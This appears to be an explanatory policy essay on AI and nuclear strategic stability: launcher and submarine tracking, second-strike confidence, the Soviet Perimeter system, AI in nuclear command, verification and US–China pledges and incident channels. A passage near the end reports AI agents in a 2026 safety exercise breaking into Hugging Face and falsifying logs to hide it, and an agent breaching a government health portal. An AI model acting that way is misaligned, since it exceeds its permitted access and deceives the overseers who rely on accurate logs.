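Many nuclear powers protect their second-strike capability by hiding some of their weapons. Mobile launchers drive around large areas of countryside, and submarines patrol underwater for long periods. An enemy who could find them all might be able to destroy them before they fired.

AI could help with the search. Drones could watch roads for long periods, and software could combine their video with satellite images and intercepted signals almost in real time. At sea, an enemy could place sensors in narrow passages that submarines have to cross, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes Task Force Ocean, a US Navy research effort that sought to build ocean datasets and train software to track submarines better than people can.

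Governments and their advisers take seriously the risk that AI could expose nuclear forces. Su and colleagues cite researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing who wrote in 2018 that China and Russia were increasingly worried about American technology for tracking mobile launchers. They also cite a 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, which warned that AI and better sensors could expose American submarines. The report recommended that the United States build mobile land-based missiles as a supplement, although these are the kind of weapon that the Chinese researchers feared AI would expose.

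### Reasons to doubt it

Horowitz gives several reasons to think that AI will not make these forces easy to destroy. An attacker has to find every launcher at about the same time, pass the locations to its weapons, and hit the launchers before they move. Suppose a launcher travels at 40 kilometres an hour, analysis takes ten minutes, and a missile takes another 20 to arrive. When the missile arrives, the launcher could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of where it was seen, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. If AI cuts the analysis to one minute, the area shrinks to about 620 square kilometres, which is still far too large for a single conventional warhead.

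The attacker could send the missile new coordinates in flight, but this requires a sensor that never loses sight of the launcher and a link the defender can't jam. The launcher's crew will also use tunnels, forests, decoys or bad weather to hide.

Submarines are even harder to find. Small underwater drones have little room for batteries, and they can't easily communicate through water. Horowitz thinks that finding even British and Chinese submarines, which have to go through known narrow passages, would require so many sensors that batteries and electronics would have to improve a lot, as well as AI. A submarine detected in a passage could also be 240 kilometres away a day later, travelling at 10 kilometres an hour.

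Most of these obstacles are physical, so rapid progress in AI models does not remove them, though it might help engineers design better sensors and batteries. The obstacles also do not guarantee that submarines will stay hidden. The United States tracked noisy Soviet submarines in the 1960s, long before modern AI. Horowitz accepts that the danger would grow if AI, batteries, communications and strike weapons all improved faster than most experts expect.

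A larger force is also harder to destroy completely. If an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, a country with 20 launchers has a 36 per cent chance of losing them all. A country with 200 would keep ten on average, and its chance of losing every one would be less than 1 in 25,000. This calculation assumes that each launcher's survival is independent of the others'. An attack on communications could break that assumption, because surviving launchers are useless if none can receive an order.

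SIPRI reaches a similar conclusion without calculations. It expects important parts of the second-strike forces of technologically advanced states to remain survivable in the near term, but thinks smaller forces, such as those India, Pakistan and North Korea rely on, may become more vulnerable.

### Why a false belief can be as dangerous

Suppose the attacker's real chance of destroying each of the 20 launchers is 50 per cent. The chance of losing all of them is then about one in a million, and their owner could safely ignore a doubtful warning. If its leaders wrongly believe the chance is 95 per cent for each launcher, they will expect to lose all 20 in more than a third of such attacks. They may then decide to launch on warning or give local commanders advance permission to fire.

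The attacker might know that its tracking software is poor, but it would have trouble proving this to its rival. If it showed the rival a failed search, the rival would suspect it of hiding a better system. The attacker may also prefer to keep the rival uncertain.

The attacker could hold the false belief instead. If its software found every launcher in exercises against its own forces, its leaders might expect the same result against an enemy that hides its launchers better. The players in the cyber wargame who attacked nuclear systems made this kind of mistake when they ignored warnings about the limits of their secret exploit. This error is probably rarer than exaggerated fear, since a leader who orders a first strike risks national destruction if even a few enemy missiles survive, but its consequences would be much more immediate.

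Fear of tracking also affects what countries build. SIPRI thinks China's nuclear build-up is probably due in part to worry about advanced American conventional weapons, which analysts expect to become more autonomous. The United States says China's new silos are one sign that China may be moving towards launch on warning. A retired Chinese rocket force officer, Yang Chengjun, has claimed that China can retaliate before an enemy's nuclear weapons land. Having more missiles makes China less vulnerable to a first strike, which could make a crisis safer. Launch on warning would work against that, because it leaves less time to discover a false alarm.

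### Second-strike confidence and dangerous uses of AI

Horowitz argues that the more confident a state is in its second-strike capability, the less likely it is to use AI in dangerous ways in its nuclear forces. Automation may offer speed or endurance, but it also brings new errors. A state that expects to be able to retaliate gains little from the speed and has little reason to accept the errors, while one that fears losing its nuclear forces in the first minutes of an attack may think the risk worthwhile.

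Leaders who overestimate the threat of a first strike would also overestimate the case for automatic retaliation. As an invented example, suppose an automatic system would cause an accidental launch with a probability of 1 in 10,000 a year. If a state's leaders think the system would cut the yearly chance of a successful enemy first strike from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, they would expect it to prevent five disasters for each one it causes. But if their submarines are already so safe that the chance is 1 in 100,000, the system would cause at least ten times as many disasters as it could prevent. No government could estimate the real probabilities with much confidence.

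The argument implies that the United States will be cautious, and senior American officials have been unenthusiastic about AI in core nuclear tasks. The US Air Force decided against an uncrewed nuclear version of its B-21 bomber. Horowitz expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to be more tempted by automation because they may see their forces as highly vulnerable.

Russia has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear bombers and in Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that would reportedly operate autonomously. Horowitz notes that people disagree about whether Poseidon exists and how close it is to deployment. Russia has a large and varied nuclear force, so a lack of second-strike capability doesn't obviously explain this interest. Horowitz points instead to Russia's perceived conventional inferiority to the United States, which could make it rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. This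 explanation is plausible, but it means that second-strike confidence alone can't predict which states will take risks.

The type of government could also matter, because an autocrat who distrusts his officers may prefer software that can't refuse an order. Russia and North Korea fit this explanation as well as they fit the one based on vulnerability, so neither is a good test of which is right. Pakistan might be a better test if outsiders could find out what it does. A vulnerable state also has other ways to protect itself, such as building more launchers or keeping uncrewed submarines at sea for longer. The second option could make its deterrent safer from attack but more prone to accidents, because nobody on board could correct an error.

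Horowitz calls his claim an empirical question that the coming years will help answer. For now, it is a reasonable expectation supported by very few cases.

### The Soviet Perimeter system

The Soviet "dead hand", also known as Perimeter, was a partly automated system designed out of fear of a first strike. According to most accounts, if it detected a nuclear attack, it would notify the General Staff, the top military headquarters in Moscow, and wait for an answer. If none came, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders and fire communication rockets, which would broadcast the order to attack the United States. Perimeter used no machine learning. Horowitz writes that there is disagreement about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

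If local commanders had received authority to fire and could still decide for themselves, one of them might have refused after a false alarm, as Petrov refused to trust his computer. If they had received an order they had to obey, the launch would in practice have been automatic. An American planner who didn't know which arrangement existed could not tell whether killing the Soviet leadership would prevent retaliation or guarantee it.

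Perimeter might have made a crisis safer, because Soviet leaders who expected it to retaliate after their deaths would have had less reason to launch on a doubtful warning. It could also have discouraged an attack on those leaders, but only if the Americans knew about it and believed it would work.

Perimeter's weakness was that an attack on command networks could have produced one of the conditions for launch. If false detection of a nuclear attack and accidental silence from Moscow each had a 1 in 1,000 chance on a given day, and were independent, both would happen on only one day in a million. But if a conventional attack had already cut Moscow's communications, a false detection alone would have been enough, raising the daily risk to 1 in 1,000. An attacker trying to win a conventional war quickly could have created this danger without knowing that Perimeter existed.

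The United States also automated part of the process, though at a different point. A person had to decide that the country was under attack and activate the Emergency Action Message system, which then automatically delivered the launch order to commanders in the field. Automation made the steps after the decision faster.

### What is known about AI in nuclear command today

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, an article for the Arms Control Association's magazine, Shanahan (2025) found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal nuclear decision procedures. Several governments have promised to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Su and colleagues write that AI has not yet been directly linked to the warning systems that countries are building for faster launch, although many nuclear-armed states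 have explored using AI in early warning.

Public evidence can't settle the matter because states keep most details of NC3 secret. They also define the term differently. Su and colleagues explain that in China it refers mainly to the software and applications of command systems, while the American definition covers the infrastructure for everything from monitoring events to directing forces. Two governments could therefore give honest but incompatible answers when asked whether their NC3 contains AI.

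American commanders' statements can also be read in more than one way. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, told senators that the command would use AI and machine learning to "enable and accelerate decision-making". He added that AI would stay subordinate to human authority. This need not contradict Shanahan, since a command can use AI to sort reports without connecting it to a launch system, but whether the two statements agree depends on how "directly" is interpreted.

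Shanahan worries more about AI influencing nuclear decisions indirectly, which he considers almost certain to happen. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and many more conventional sensors and networks feed into them or could. Suppose an image model wrongly labels some trucks as missile launchers. A language model includes them in a summary of unusual activity, an analyst quotes the summary, and a nuclear planner reads the analyst's report. The planner sees a human analyst's judgement, although two AI models outside NC3 shaped it.

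This example is hypothetical, and intelligence reports have always repeated other people's mistakes, but AI could produce many more reports that do. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning. This rule would be useful and easy to adopt, but it only works if analysts know which of their sources used AI.

He also warns that even the perception that a state is putting AI into nuclear command, or considering less human oversight, could be destabilising. A foreign planner who read Cotton's testimony would have to decide, probably with little public evidence, whether accelerated decision-making meant faster translation of intercepted messages or software that recommends a launch.

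## Ways for rivals to reduce the uncertainty

General Cotton could have told senators exactly which nuclear command tasks would use AI. That might have reassured foreign planners, but they would also have learned which computers to attack in a war. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman describe this problem as a trade-off between transparency and security, because the information a rival needs to believe a promise may also help it fight.

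### Why a promise about software is hard to check

Suppose, using invented numbers, that governments A and B both want an agreement that no missile battery will fire at an aircraft unless a person approves. The agreement is worth 10 to each. A government that secretly breaks it gains 8 if nobody notices and loses 12 if inspectors catch it, so it gains on average by cheating if the chance of being caught is below 40 per cent. A and B could give inspectors one of three levels of access.

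| What inspectors see | Chance of catching a cheat | Security loss to each side |
|---|---|---|
| A demonstration that the owner arranges | 5% | 1 |
| A sample of approval records | 25% | 6 |
| The code, settings and network of every battery | 70% | 30 |

A demonstration or a sample of records would not deter cheating. Full access would deter it, but each government would lose 30 to gain 10, so A and B sign nothing, even if both meant to keep the promise. If they wanted to limit missile silos instead, satellite photographs might catch 90 per cent of violations and each side would lose 3, so both would have good reason to sign.

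AI in command systems has both of the properties that Vaynman and Volpe consider: it is dual-use, meaning it has civilian and military purposes, and it is widely integrated into other systems. A headquarters may use Maven for anything from spare parts to targeting, so an inspector checking compliance with an agreement has to look at the staff's actual work to see how they use it. That work runs through sensors, links and databases that also serve other missions, so the inspector would see far more than the agreement covers.

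CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) raises the possibility that AI tools for collecting and analysing intelligence could make military power much easier to judge. A government that expects its rival to discover something anyway loses less by revealing it. But the integration of AI into command and control is still very hard to observe from outside. In some models of technology races, rivals also take more risks when they learn that they are evenly matched.

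Governments can also use confidence-building measures, which fall short of binding limits. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* distinguishes these measures from arms control because they rely on openness and cooperation instead of agreed limits. In *AI and International Security*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, Puscas also counts verification and constraints on forces as confidence-building measures.

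### What each measure would disclose

| Measure | What a rival could check | What a government could fake | Uncertainty it would reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of doctrine | Whether training and exercises fit the published rules | The settings in use, especially in war | Which decisions commanders leave to software |
| Shared testing standards | Whether the test methods are sound | The results | How often a rival's software fails |
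| Notice of exercises | Whether forces move at the stated time and place | The purpose of the movement | Whether unusual activity means an attack |
| Incidents agreement | How ships, aircraft and drones behave when they meet | Whether a person or software is in control | How a machine will act at close quarters |
| Crisis hotline | Whether events follow the caller's prediction | The caller's explanation | Whether an incident was deliberate |
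| Limits on attacking command systems | Physical strikes | Hidden access to networks | What an attack on a radar or satellite means |
| Technical inspection | Equipment and code on the day of the visit | Anything the owner changes later | What a system can do without a person |

The easiest measure is a statement of doctrine. Suppose a government announces that the software at its naval base may label aircraft but can't release missiles. Officers in a neighbouring country could check this by timing how fast the base's missile batteries respond in exercises, although a commander could fool them by adding a 30-second delay to automatic fire. Lying is still risky for the government, because its own officers may believe the statement and object when they see the software doing something else.

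Testing standards can help even if the rival is dishonest. If state A shows its rival, B, how to test warning software under jamming, B's software may give fewer false alarms even if B lies about its test results. A should share the method but not its own test cases, since these could show B which kinds of jamming work against A's system. A also has to accept that B's software will work better in a war.

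Giving notice of exercises can backfire when one side forgets to do it. Suppose B's network goes onto a war footing for five exercises a year, and would do the same before an attack, which A expects about once a century. Without any system of notice, A should put the chance of an attack at 0.2 per cent each time it sees this pattern. If B announces nine exercises out of ten, and would not announce an attack, the chance rises to about 2 per cent each time A sees the pattern without notice. That is still low, but an exercise B forgot to announce would look ten times as likely to be an attack as it would if B never announced exercises. B could also announce an exercise to disguise an attack.

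The United States and the Soviet Union used the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement to avoid miscalculation when their forces met. A version for AI could require uncrewed vessels to stay a set distance from warships and to show a signal when no operator is steering. Each side could check the distance by radar without seeing any code. Such rules might be necessary, according to CNAS, because people can follow an order like "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", while an autonomous system follows its programmed rules even when they no longer make sense. CNAS wrote this before modern language models, which can interpret such an order, though perhaps differently each time.

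An incidents agreement would reveal very little about decision support systems. A ship that turns towards a rival's ship looks the same on radar whether or not software recommended the turn. The agreement could require both navies to report whether software contributed to a collision, but neither could easily check the other's report.

A hotline lets leaders ask about an event while it is happening. For example, if a drone crosses a border, the side that sent it can call to say that the crossing was an accident and that the drone will turn back within four minutes. The caller could be lying about the accident, but the other side can check whether the drone turns back. If it does, that shows somebody controls the drone, though the crossing may still have been deliberate. The hotline also has to survive attacks on communications, because that is when leaders need it most.

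Limits on attacking command systems would address the case in which A destroys B's radar to protect its own fleet and B fears a nuclear attack. But B would first have to tell A which radars matter to its nuclear forces, and if A later broke the agreement, it would have a list of targets. B would also be tempted to add ordinary headquarters to the list. Cyber operations are even harder to limit, because hackers who break into a network to spy can often use the same access for sabotage. Even if B found the intruders, it might not know whether A planned to break the agreement.

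Technical inspection worked for some nuclear weapons because inspectors could measure something physical. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, and the two looked alike from outside. Experts developed equipment that told the two missiles apart by their neutron emissions, with little disruption to the missile force. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, nothing comparable exists for AI because methods for working out what happens inside a model do not yet give evidence that all experts would accept. An owner could also load different software after the inspectors leave.

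A government could make inspection easier by building a step that requires a human into the hardware. If a launcher couldn't fire until somebody turned a key in a circuit, inspectors could examine the circuit without reading the targeting code. They might miss a second, hidden circuit, and they couldn't tell whether the person with the key would think before turning it. This might be practical for a few hundred nuclear launchers, but hardly for a system as widespread as Maven.

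### Promises of human control

Governments have relied mostly on statements. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and other nuclear-armed states have made similar pledges. Very few people can make that decision, so the pledge is fairly clear. But it doesn't cover software that labels a truck as a missile launcher or summarises the evidence leaders read before they decide.

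Governments have also addressed military AI more broadly in a 2023 Political Declaration, in UN resolutions and at a 2026 summit on responsible military AI. Anyone can check whether a government signed or how it voted, but this shows only what the government is willing to support in public, not which settings a particular headquarters uses.

A newer understanding between the United States and China apparently goes beyond nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing the agreement in three different ways: humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be autonomous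 for "major military actions", and nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

These would be very different rules. If the naval base's software fired one missile at an intruder without human approval, it would break a rule requiring human involvement in any military decision, but perhaps not one that covered only major actions. If a president ordered an air campaign and let software choose every target, a person would still have launched the operation. Even the strictest version depends on what "involved" means, since people were involved in both Patriot shootdowns.

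No written statement after the talks included the agreement, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.) China's public account is much vaguer. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), by the state news agency Xinhua, reported that Xi wanted the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, but did not mention any promise about military decisions. Bloomberg's report, which appeared in Mint as *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, relied on the same interview, so it does not independently confirm Bessent's account.

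Xi may well have agreed to all of this in private, but a PLA commander who read only the Chinese account would find no new rule to follow. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that without clear rules on which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. He also wanted governments to work through concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start, escalate or prolong a war.

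Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin issued a separate declaration in Shenzhen on the same day. They reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a three-way dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The text, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), contains no reference to AI. The three leaders could still discuss AI in nuclear command, but the dialogue may not get far. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times argued in *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) that three-way negotiations would be neither fair nor realistic at this stage, because China's arsenal is much smaller than the other two.

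### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

American and Chinese officials held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, during their eighth round of trade talks, according to a Chinese commerce ministry announcement reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led the dialogue. At the end of Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, both governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a communication channel for AI incidents.

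The United States and China used different names for the subject. According to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term SI. The Chinese announcement, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), still called it AI.

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He also wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Shenzhen summit does not seem to have counted as the next round, because on 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) (roughly, "What should the US–China AI dialogue discuss next?") still described the dialogue as due that month. The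 Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 gave the date as 27 November in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("The US–China AI dialogue takes the stage"). Neither government appears to have published a result, and it is unclear whether the incident channel has opened.

The channel needs staff to answer calls and an agreed definition of an incident. Before the Shenzhen summit, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether an incident would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and would probably need to employ technical staff to do so.

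A Chinese state-linked commentary, 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the US–China AI dialogue in November discuss?"), proposed a similar agenda, with common grades of risk, deadlines for reporting incidents, rules on which information to share, and consequences for governments that fail to report. The consequences would be the hardest part to apply, because an outsider would first have to discover the unreported incident.

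Most examples in this debate concern AI that escapes its owner's control, not AI used in headquarters. During a safety exercise in July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide the breach by falsifying logs. An OpenAI agent also breached an Australian government health data portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, pointed out that if agents like these got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how one government would convince the other that this was not a deliberate attack.

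An incident channel could help in a case like that. Suppose technicians at the naval base find a foreign AI agent inside their radar software. The government responsible could call, identify the agent, explain what its developers had meant it to do and offer to shut it down. The commander would then have less reason to attack while her network still worked. But to investigate, the caller would want to know how the technicians had found the agent and what it had reached, details the base would prefer to keep secret. Triolo told VOA that the channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that whether it lasted would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

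Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution added that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders. But a call about one incident would not tell either government how far the other had built AI into its forces or which decisions its officers left to software.

Military officers might be better placed to discuss that, and they already meet. The Chinese and US militaries' working group on crisis communication met for the fourth time on 2 and 3 November, in Washington. From 18 to 20 November, the two militaries met in Shanghai under their Military Maritime Consultative Agreement and reviewed the rules of behaviour for ships and aircraft that encounter each other, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The PLA Navy did not list AI among the subjects. The two countries therefore discuss AI through trade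 officials, not through the naval officers who discuss dangerous encounters. Adding uncrewed vessels to the existing rules would be a small step and would not require a treaty.

Larger steps look unlikely for now. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said the September summit's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could support. Kyle Chan, another Brookings scholar, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed to draw up an action plan for a "relationship of strategic stability", but they seem to mean less nuclear deterrence than steady relations in general, including trade and drug control. They expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

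### Whether pledges that nobody can check are useful

A government may keep an unverifiable pledge because it has no reason to break it. A state that trusts its second-strike capability has little to gain from automating nuclear launch decisions, so its rivals can believe a promise of human control without inspections. The promise may still be worth making in public, because rivals planning for the worst case might otherwise assume that the state had automated those decisions.

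Pledges also affect people inside the government that makes them. An officer who receives a proposal for an automatic system can point to the president's promise and ask how the system complies. Legislators and journalists can ask the same question, at least in countries that allow it. Negotiating a pledge also gives officials from both countries practice in talking to each other. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) makes the same point about the incident line.

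The main argument against pledges of human control is that they are weak evidence of what a government does. Suppose country A thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that country B lets software fire on aircraft without human approval. If 90 per cent of governments that require approval would make the pledge, and 80 per cent of those that do not would also make it, B's pledge should lower A's estimate only to about 47 per cent. The pledge would endanger A's pilots if A took it as proof of human control and sent them closer to B's coast.

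Vague wording in an agreement could do more damage than lying. Suppose B's battery automatically shoots down a drone. B's officers think the agreement allowed this because it covers only major military actions, but A's leaders remember it as covering any military decision. They conclude that B broke its word and begin to doubt its nuclear pledge too. Without the agreement, they might have treated the loss of the drone as an ordinary incident.

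Governments may also abandon restraint once a war starts. CNAS notes that policymakers in the late nineteenth century correctly foresaw the dangers of poison gas and weapons dropped from the air. But their rules were often poorly suited to the weapons that followed, and restraint frequently collapsed in war even when both sides had wanted it.

These objections are much stronger for air defence and targeting than for nuclear launch. A pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear launch is probably worth having, because most nuclear-armed states would lose little by keeping it. But a commander who fears a faster rival will be tempted to break a similar pledge about air defence or targeting early in a war. For those systems, a rule on how close a drone may come to a warship would probably reassure a rival more than a promise about who controls the drone, because the ship's crew can measure the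 distance.
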